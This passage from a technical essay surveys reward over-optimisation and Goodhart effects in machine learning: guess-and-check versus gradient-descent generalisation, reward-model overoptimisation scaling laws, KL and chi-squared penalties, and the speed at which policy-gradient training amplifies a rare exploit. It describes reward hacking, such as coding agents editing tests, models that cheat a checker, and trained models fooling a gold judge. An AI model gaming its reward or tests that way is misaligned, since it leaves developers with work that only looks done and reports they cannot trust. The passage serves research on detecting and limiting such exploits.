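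Removing such errors from a classifier has proved very difficult. According to Carlini, researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years. He demonstrated an attack on a defence published at a leading security conference. The defended classifier was 92 per cent accurate on normal images, and its developers' own attack appeared to make it more accurate. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack followed the slope in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent. Even the best defences have improved little on the standard benchmark since 2020.

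The adversarial attack needs the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Text has no such gradient because a word can't change by a small amount, and Carlini notes that attacks on language models therefore need other search methods. Policy-gradient training doesn't use this gradient either. It learns from sampled outputs, so it can reinforce an error in the reward only after a sample has exploited that error. Adversarial examples are therefore poor evidence of how easily reward training finds an exploit, though they are good evidence of how many errors a learned score contains.

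Engineers run into the same difficulty when they design by gradient ascent. They test some molecules or robot bodies, train a network to predict how well a design will perform, and then change the design to raise the prediction. The search tends to move beyond the range of tested designs to a region where the network overestimates performance, so the resulting design scores high but performs badly. Conservative objective models, which Brandon Trabucco and colleagues proposed in 2021, address this by running gradient ascent during training and lowering the predictions for the designs it reaches, while holding the predictions for tested designs in place. Like the proxy that learned V's gradients, such a model is fitted to account for the later search.

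### Search over weights: guess and check

One reply to Garrabrant pointed out that learning theory already studies a version of his question, in which the search is over a network's weights, U is performance on the training data, and V is performance on new data. A network with far more weights than training examples can reach a perfect U with many different settings of those weights, some with a good V and some with a terrible one. Gradient descent usually finds a setting with a good V. If random sampling does too, the good V comes from the network's architecture rather than from gradient descent.

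*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with guess and check, which repeatedly draws all of a network's weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. The networks were small, with over 10,000 weights, and sorted images into two classes. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images, because the number of draws needed grows so quickly with the number of images. A classifier that guesses at random labels 16 images correctly once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 images once in 4.3 billion.

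In a talk about the work, Chiang and colleagues noted that such a network can fit its training images perfectly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. But the networks found by guess and check had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses random batches of data. This result led to the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up far more space than those that do poorly. For larger training sets, the team used other searches without gradients, including one that changes a single weight at a time, and again found similar accuracy. Those searches are local, so they don't test the hypothesis directly.

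Chiang and colleagues grouped the networks by training loss, after rescaling the weights, and compared SGD with guess and check only within each group. They said SGD would have done much better without this grouping, because most networks from guess and check had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem. The earlier experiments had started SGD from weights drawn between −1 and 1, which are unusually large. The loss on one example is

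ln(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. Its slope has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.27 at m = 1 but only about 0.000000002 at m = 20. A network with large weights produces large values of m, so training practically stops as soon as every answer is right. With smaller weights, SGD keeps going and moves the boundary between the classes further away from the training images.

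Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with each method, all of which classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 perfectly. With the large starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. The accuracy of guess and check did not change, because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant does not change which class these networks predict. They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. Further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of these networks, even though they already fitted the data perfectly.

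At equal training accuracy, then, gradient descent achieved a much better V. But U may not have been equal, because SGD optimises the loss and had pushed it lower. To check this, Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after a single pass through the data, when its rescaled losses were similar to those from guess and check. The SGD networks still had better test accuracy at a given loss.

Random sampling still learns fairly well. Its accuracy of 83 per cent from 16 images is far above chance, even though it favours only the solutions that take up the most weight space. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the architecture, because networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. Bad networks with a low loss exist, but random sampling rarely finds them. It no longer gave good results with an architecture built to lack this preference for simplicity.

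### Width, depth and a proof

Peleg and Hein found that SGD improved as networks got wider, while guess and check stayed about the same. Adding layers made guess and check worse and made SGD either worse or no better, at least on these tiny training sets.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that sampling can be far worse than gradient descent. They studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network in which the product of several weight matrices has to reproduce an unknown matrix from a few measurements. In their experiments, the unknown matrix had 25 entries (5 rows by 5 columns) and the training data were 15 measurements, which left the answer unconstrained in 10 directions. But the true matrix had rank one, so every row was a multiple of the same row. Nine numbers describe such a matrix, so 15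 measurements are enough for a learner biased towards low rank.

As the weight matrices get wider, a random product of them looks more like a matrix of independent random entries. When the entries are independent, fitting the 15 measurements gives no information about the other 10 directions. Alexander and colleagues proved that, in the limit, networks found by guess and check do no better on new measurements than networks drawn without looking at the data. With normally distributed weights, the advantage of guess and check shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. Gradient descent from small starting weights provably finds nearly the right matrix in the simplest version, with two layers and no nonlinearity.

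Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so a deep network that fits the measurements is very likely to predict the unmeasured parts of the matrix correctly too. The chance that it doesn't shrinks like 1/d, where d is the number of layers. Random sampling therefore generalizes well here without gradient descent. However, the second proof requires the true matrix to have rank one as well. The deep network's bias toward rank one helps because it matches the true matrix, and it would hurt if the true matrix had a higher rank.

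These theorems are about a model much simpler than a real network, and some of their conditions are strict. The result on width covers only activation functions with a certain symmetry and assumes a fixed threshold for what counts as fitting the data. But the theorems show that neither answer can hold for all networks, because a randomly drawn network with perfect U can have a V that is almost perfect or no better than chance.

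### Counting networks instead of drawing them

Guess and check isn't practical for many more than 32 images. With ten classes instead of two, a random guesser gets 30 images right only once in 10³⁰ tries. Physicists have a method that avoids this problem, because they often need to know how many arrangements of a material have a given energy when only a tiny fraction do.

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied such a method to a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. The most common networks with a perfect training score had very high test accuracy, and adding layers raised it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to four learning tasks. They estimated how much of parameter space is taken up by networks with each combination of training loss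 and test performance. At a low training loss, the most common networks generally did at least as well on new data as networks trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 images and Yang and colleagues far more, so Pakman and colleagues studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Each network weight was either +1 or −1, so the smallest network, with 75,958 weights, had 2^75,958 possible settings.

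Their aim was to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The method is a random walk. At each step it flips a few weights, usually between three and nine, and measures the new accuracies A′ and Q′. It accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

If the new combination is currently estimated to be 100 times as common as the old one, the walk accepts the move one time in 100. It always accepts a move to a combination estimated to be rarer. With the right values of g, it would visit every combination equally often.

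Nobody knows g in advance, so the walk starts with equal estimates of it for every combination and corrects them as it goes. Each visit multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a factor f, which makes a return less likely. Once the visits are spread almost evenly, f is replaced by its square root and the visit count restarts. f starts at about 2.718 and ends within 0.00001 of 1. Several walks run in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and sometimes swap networks. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

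For networks that get every training image right, the number of settings peaks sharply at one value of Q, so random sampling would almost certainly produce a network close to that peak. The table compares the peak with the test accuracy of trained networks, in per cent. Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing instead of MNIST's digits, and "full" means gradient descent on all the training data at every step.

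| Training images | Network | MNIST, sampling | MNIST, full | MNIST, SGD | Fashion, sampling | Fashion, full | Fashion, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Basic | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Basic | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
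| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Basic | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Both kinds of gradient training beat sampling in every row, by 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the biases of gradient descent matter most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. That conclusion would reconcile the earlier results.

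Every gap shrank between 30 and 300 images, but four of the twelve grew between 300 and 600. The trend also depends on how the gap is measured. On MNIST, the basic network made 1.7 times as many mistakes under sampling as under full gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent increased. On Fashion-MNIST, the same ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Extrapolating from 600 images to the amount of data used to train a language model would be guesswork, and Pakman and colleagues stress that their networks, whose weights can take only two values, differ from ordinary ones.

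Full gradient descent did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so noise from random batches can't be the main reason gradient training does better than sampling here. That noise is one proposed source of a preference for flat regions.

Gradient training sometimes generalises worse than random sampling at the same loss. One example is grokking, the long delay between memorising and generalising in some networks that learn arithmetic. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this with cooling a liquid so quickly that it turns into glass before it can crystallise. Gradient-based training can lower the loss so fast that the network gets stuck among solutions that fail on new problems, even though the most common networks with the same loss solve them.

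### Why inputs and weights give different answers

In most of these experiments, gradient descent over weights results in a better V than sampling does, but the opposite is true for adversarial examples and the first version of Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's test. This may be because the proxy's gradients match V's more closely in some cases than in others. The training loss is an average over examples from the same source as the test examples, so at the start of training its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on new data. With n examples, the expected squared error of this estimate is proportional to 1/n. Ordinary supervised learning therefore resembles the version of the test in which the proxy's gradients were approximately the same as V's. The resemblance weakens as the network starts to fit the peculiarities of individual training examples.

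More data doesn't correct a consistent flaw in the score, such as raters' preference for confident answers, because it only makes the estimate of a biased gradient more precise.

Test accuracy on similar data is an undemanding version of V. The training labels in these studies are correct, and the test images come from the same collection as the training images. A perfect training score is also not extreme, since an enormous number of networks achieve it. No network could raise its U by doing something its designers would hate, as a coding agent can by editing the tests. The guess-and-check studies compare how the two searches settle behavior that the training data don't determine, and they do not test extremal Goodhart.

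Networks with the same test accuracy can score differently on even a slightly harsher V. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports an experiment in which networks that had learned modular arithmetic were made to memorise new, noisy data. Networks sampled from the most common kind kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a standard gradient-based optimiser, dropped to about 75 per cent.

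One recent theorem does allow the labels to be wrong. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit n training examples. If a small network of width w and depth d could produce the correct labels, then the chance that the large one is wrong on a new example is, with high probability, at most about

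w × d × W × D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. The reason is again volume, because one small network corresponds to a huge number of settings of the large one. With w = 5, d = 3, W = 100, D = 10 and 1.5 million examples, the formula gives 1 per cent.

If someone corrupts m of the labels, the bound becomes

W × (w × D + m) × d / n

even though the large network has to reproduce every corrupted label. In the same example, 50 wrong labels raise the figure from 1 to 2 per cent. The proof shows that a network can fit each wrong label with a narrow spike and leave its other answers alone, though nothing guarantees that the sampled networks do it this way. So a learner can satisfy a slightly flawed proxy perfectly and still be right almost everywhere else. With 15,000 wrong labels, 1 per cent of the data, the formula gives more than 1 and the guarantee is empty.

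The theorem does not rule out errors that follow a simple rule. If a small network can reproduce the raters' labels, including the raters' preference for confident answers, then the theorem applies with those labels in place of the true ones. A randomly drawn network that fits them will, with enough data, almost certainly share the raters' bias on new questions. Gradient descent on the same labels is likely to learn that bias too.

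## Reward training against best-of-n at the same distance from the starting model

The guess-and-check experiments trained networks on correct labels, so the search had no flaw to exploit. Language models trained on a learned reward are a harder test. Researchers usually compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

### A gold model in place of people

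Because having people judge every answer is expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured true quality with a large reward model instead. This "gold" model has 6 billion parameters, and its score is V by definition. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model scores higher. Each smaller model is a proxy U whose errors they could measure exactly. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. Most of the runs had no KL penalty.

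One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top answer was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score slightly higher than that of "A sponge". Gold scores for a single question can vary erratically like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

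### How far best-of-n travels

Gao and colleagues took the distance for best-of-n to be equal to the upper bound given earlier:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 1,000 this is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats. With n = 60,000, the most they tried, it is 10.0 nats.

Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score lower than a given answer. That answer wins only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among winners, which equals ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). Among winners, ln u averages −1/n, which gives the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n.

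This derivation assumes that no two answers tie. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the bound is exact only under some assumptions. With many ties, the true distance can be much smaller. For example, if 3 per cent of a model's programs pass a pass-or-fail test, best-of-1,000 almost always returns a random passing program, which puts it only ln(1/0.03), or 3.5 nats, from the starting model.

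### Two curves

Gao and colleagues found that V rises and then falls under both methods, but along different curves. With d = √KL, the best fits were

best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β ln d)

where V is the gain over the starting model. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Setting the slope to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and reinforcement learning at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

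The table shows the general pattern using invented constants, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.15 for best-of-n and α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | Samples best-of-n needs | V, best-of-n | V, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 55 | 10²⁴ | out of reach | 0.74 |
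| 400 | 10¹⁷⁴ | out of reach | 0.01 |

Reinforcement learning improves and then worsens V more slowly per nat than best-of-n does, but it can also move much further from the starting model. Best-of-n always selects from the starting model, so doubling n adds only about 0.7 nats, and the number of samples needed becomes impractical soon after the peak. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit, because each step starts from where the last one ended. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that has moved 10 nats will have moved about 40 after twice as many steps, a distance for which best-of-n would need around 6 × 10¹⁷ samples. In the table, the run loses its whole gain (bottom row) after only 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach its peak.

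Some of the slowness is also inefficiency. Gao and colleagues note that changes unrelated to the reward still add to the KL divergence. For example, if a model uses two equally good greetings equally often and training makes it always use the first, it has moved 0.69 nats for no gain. Ten such changes move it further than best-of-1,000 does.

Best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence when rewards are bounded, at least in the limit, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also connects best-of-n to this trade-off mathematically. Best-of-n does well in simple unbounded cases too. If scores are standard normal, best-of-1,000 raises the average by 3.24 at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, where no method can raise it by more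 than √(2 × KL), or 3.44. But the score it raises so efficiently is U, including U's errors. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise.

The two methods were much more alike when compared at the same proxy score, as Garrabrant wanted. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in U to produce the same V, so best-of-n was safer at low scores. Later, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in V. These results cover only one family of models and one kind of flaw, but they don't support the claim that either method is always better at a matched score.

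Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart explains most of the fall in V, because optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the proxy was accurate. Regressional error alone would let V keep rising. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher V and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. So the larger model didn't exploit the proxy more, though two sizes are too few to show a trend. Gao and colleagues warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that are.

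### What a KL penalty adds

Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that penalising distance from the starting model gave no benefit over stopping training early. V depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. A penalised run reached a higher U than an unpenalised run at the same distance, but its V was no higher, so the extra U was all error. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

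Newer models behave similarly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, on its scores. They then trained three language models for up to 1,200 steps against judges that gave a score without reasoning first. Most runs reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, but by the end all runs were badly over-optimised according to the gold judge. Larger training judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline that followed. A KL penalty did not prevent the decline. Training against judges that reasoned before scoring produced models with high gold scores, but those models had learned to write answers that fooled the gold judge as well.

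A formula in *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, helps explain why the penalty is weak. If training fully optimises the penalised objective, the relative probability of two outputs is

p₁/p₂ = (q₁/q₂) × e^((U₁ − U₂)/β)

where q stands for the starting model's probabilities and β is the strength of the penalty. When the starting model finds a good answer and an exploit equally likely, only the proxy separates them. If the exploit scores 1 point higher and β is 0.1, it ends up 22,000 times as likely as the good answer. Raising β to 1 reduces this to 2.7 times, but it weakens the preference for better answers over worse ones just as much.

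Measuring distance from a more recent model may help. Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the reference model in the penalty with the current one. This gave a better gold score than either a fixed penalty or one that they gradually weakened while keeping the original reference. They suggest that resetting keeps the model near a region where the reward model has proved accurate. PPO also limits each update relative to a recent model, and Gao and colleagues noticed that this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they didn't know why.

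### How far a given amount of data allows

A proxy trained on more comparisons should stay accurate further from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they could not fit a clean law to it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed V with standard deviation σ, a prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant, and the developers have M pairwise comparisons. With a KL budget of K, the gain in average V is at most

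σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The first term arises because moving K nats from the starting model can raise the average of a normal variable by at most σ√(2K). The second arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the developers know nothing about the rest. About 2pM of the covered responses are relevant to a given prompt, and that number of normal draws limits how good the best one can be expected to be.

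Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. If p is 0.01, the two terms are equal at 8.7 nats with 300,000 comparisons, and the gain is at most 4.2σ. With 30 million comparisons, they are equal at 13.3 nats, and the gain is at most 5.2σ. This 100-fold increase in data allows about 100 times as many samples in best-of-n, but only about a quarter more steps in reinforcement learning if KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps. Nobody knows p for a real task, so the rule shows how the budget should grow but not where it should start. The theorem implies only that gains stop at this point, and whether V then falls depends on the proxy's errors.

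They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each setting, they trained ten proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average V that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Log M explained 99.0 per cent, too close to √(log M) to tell which fitted better. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better. When they added realistic noise to the labels, the fit dropped to around 95 or 96 per cent.

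Aouad and colleagues also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 samples in proportion to e^(U/β) and represents an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The results were nearly the same. But reweighting 8,192 samples can't move further than ln 8,192, or 9.0 nats, from the starting model, and it can't produce an answer that isn't already among them. Aouad and colleagues leave training a model's weights to future work, so the law so far provides little information about the distances at which reinforcement learning differs most from best-of-n.

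Developers can also collect new comparisons as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would then predict. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and a fresh proxy is equally good every time, the total gain is

V = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With the constants from the table, one round with d = 4 gains 0.65, while four rounds with d = 1 gain 0.30 each, or 1.20 in total. The paper did not test this prediction, which assumes that people can judge the later answers as well as the first ones.

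### Does staying close protect against an exploit?

Reinforcement learning moves a model further from its starting point than best-of-n does, but less far than some other kinds of gradient training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while those trained by imitation lost a good deal of theirs.

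How much a model forgot depended mainly on how far it had moved from the starting model. In a small image-classification task that the researchers could train to completion, KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, whichever training method they used. For the language models, the R² was 0.71. Changes in the weights were much worse predictors. When the researchers found the set of correct labels closest to the starting model and trained the model to imitate them, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning.

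Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, so it reinforces things the model already does. They prove that with a pass-or-fail reward, and under suitable conditions, policy gradient converges to the perfect-scoring model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting under reinforcement learning, in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and gave the same explanation. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without this penalty the objective makes no reference to the starting model, so the preference for nearby solutions must come from the training process.

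This is a real form of restraint, but neither group tested it with a flawed reward. In the earlier example, the starting model's programs pass a test 3 per cent of the time. The closest model with a perfect score is the starting model restricted to passing programs. If 2 per cent of the starting model's programs are honest solutions and 1 per cent cheat, that closest model cheats a third of the time and is 3.5 nats from the start. A model that always passes honestly is 3.9 nats away, so a preference for closeness slightly favours the model that sometimes cheats. If only one program in a million cheated and 2 per cent were still honest solutions, the closest perfect scorer would cheat about once in 20,000 attempts. Closeness therefore protects well against exploits that the starting model hardly ever produces, but poorly against ones it already uses.

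Real training doesn't always preserve these proportions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer to multiply single digits, with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. At the start, 12.8 per cent of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each accepted wrong answer worked for only one question, training reduced this share to 2.5 per cent, because the checker rejected that answer on the other questions, and training on them lowered its probability through the shared weights. When one wrong answer worked for every question, the share averaged 16 per cent after training but varied widely between runs, and tripling the learning rate raised it by 60 percentage points. A strong KL penalty kept the share at its starting value, but when each wrong answer worked for only one question, the penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

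The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Gao and colleagues averaged over the trained model's outputs, whereas the measure that best predicted forgetting averages over the starting model's. Suppose training raises an exploit from one output in a million to one in ten and leaves the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged. The divergence is 1.06 nats by Gao and colleagues' measure but only 0.11 by the other, because the starting model almost never produces the exploit. A model can therefore look close to its starting point by the measure that tracks forgetting and still have learned a new exploit.

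### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO and similar preference-training methods use no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these methods still over-optimise. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using three such methods and seven penalty strengths. They used GPT-4's comparisons of the summaries with human-written ones as a proxy for V.

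As the models moved further from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the best results often came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but the curve they had found for best-of-n, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well.

The cause is partly in the loss. For one pair of answers, DPO minimises

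−ln σ(β × [ln(p_w/q_w) − ln(p_l/q_l)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), p and q are the trained and starting models' probabilities, and w and l mark the better and the worse answer. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.2. If the better one falls to 0.1 and the worse one to 0.01, the loss improves even though the good answer has become less likely. The remaining 0.29 of probability has gone to answers that nobody compared, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones. In a toy problem with a single preference, Rafailov and colleagues saw all three methods shift substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

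IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error around a fixed target margin, over-optimised less than the other methods and stayed closer to the starting model. With the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. All the methods used gradient descent, so the difference came from IPO's loss, which rises again once the margin exceeds its target.

### Penalties other than KL

KL divergence charges little for making a very rare output somewhat common. Chi-squared divergence charges much more:

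χ² = Σ p²/q − 1

KL divergence averages the logarithm of p/q over the trained model's outputs, while χ² averages p/q itself and subtracts 1. In the earlier example, where the model stops using one of its two greetings, the harmless change has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and a χ² of 1. Raising an exploit's probability from one in a million to 1 per cent gives a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats but a χ² of 100. A KL penalty is therefore about eight times larger for the greeting change than for the exploit, while a χ² penalty is about 100 times larger for the exploit.

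Limiting χ² also gives a guarantee closer to that of best-of-n. Best-of-100 has a χ² of about 49. Training with the same χ² could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to 0.7 per cent. This is above the 0.01 per cent limit for best-of-100, but far below the roughly 30 per cent possible when training has the same KL divergence as best-of-100.

There is a matching bound on the proxy's errors. If ε is their typical (root-mean-square) size on the starting model's outputs, their average size on the trained model's outputs is at most

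√(1 + χ²) × ε

With ε = 0.05 and χ² = 3, the average error is at most 0.1. This bound also covers heavy-tailed errors with finite variance. The model that gained 15 points of pure error at a distance of 0.02 nats from the starting model has a χ² of about 5 million. Aminian and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues use a χ² penalty to remedy the problems of best-of-n with large n. Aminian and colleagues analysed soft best-of-n, an existing variant that picks one of the n samples at random, giving higher-scoring samples a greater chance. It reduced over-optimisation in their experiments, especially with poor reward models.

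*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared χ² penalties with KL penalties in five environments, including one in which an agent controls a patient's blood glucose. The χ² penalties often led to a higher true reward. The paper also compared penalising how much the agent's individual actions differ from a trusted policy's with penalising how much the situations it ends up in differ. The second always worked better. Penalties on actions can miss harm because small changes in each dose can add up to very different glucose levels. But the comparison used the best strength for each kind of penalty, which developers who can't measure V would have to guess.

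All these penalties also depend on the starting model. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), staying close to a reference model gives near-optimal results only if the reference or the proxy is already good enough, and loosening the penalty to allow more improvement makes exploits possible again. For instance, suppose a model already cheats on 30 per cent of its attempts and solves the task honestly on 10 per cent. Both penalties are then smaller for always cheating (a KL divergence of 1.2 nats and a χ² of 2.3) than for always being honest (2.3 nats and a χ² of 9).

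## How reinforcement learning finds and amplifies a loophole

The more often the starting model already produces an exploit, the closer the exploit is to that model. This frequency also strongly affects what reward training does with the exploit, because a policy gradient, unlike argmax, can't favour an exploit the model has never produced.

### Waiting for the first sample

For each sampled attempt, training moves the weights by

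η × (reward − baseline) × ∇ln p(attempt)

where p(attempt) is the probability the model gave to that attempt. An exploit that never appears adds nothing to this sum. Its probability can still drift, because behaviours share weights and probabilities have to add up to 1, but its high reward has no influence on the drift.

An exploit with a one-in-a-million probability per attempt has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a million attempts, the same as in best-of-n with a million samples. *MiMo-V2.6* uses a batch size of about 25,000 attempts per step, so a million attempts take only 40 steps. An exploit with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would almost certainly not appear in any run.

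If an exploit appears about once in a million samples, best-of-n would need about another million samples to find it again. A policy gradient makes the exploit a little more likely each time it appears, so finding it again takes fewer samples.

### How fast a rare exploit grows

Suppose a model has two behaviours, an exploit with probability p and an honest attempt with probability 1 − p, and the exploit earns Δ more reward. The model gives each behaviour a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two behaviours is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between the scores. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the slope of the average reward with respect to any behaviour's score as

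the behaviour's probability × (its reward − the average reward)

For the exploit this is p(1 − p)Δ, and for the honest attempt it is the same with a minus sign. The difference s therefore grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p)Δ. A small change in s changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Growing from 0.1 per cent to half of all attempts takes about 506/Δ.

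Most of that time passes while the exploit is very rare. If Δ is 1, its frequency takes 452 units of time to rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, 47 to rise from 1 to 10 per cent, and fewer than 7 to rise from 10 to 50 per cent. Developers who read a few dozen outputs now and then would probably see no exploits for most of the run, then a sudden jump in how often they appear.

The natural gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, gives

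dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

Now the odds of the exploit grow by a factor of e^Δ in every unit of time. They take ln(999)/Δ, or about 6.9/Δ, units of time to rise from 1:999 to even. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this rule is the same as multiplicative weights, an older method that repeatedly multiplies each option's weight according to how well that option has done.

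Many developers of language models use GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of G attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G. The lone success then has a weight of

(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

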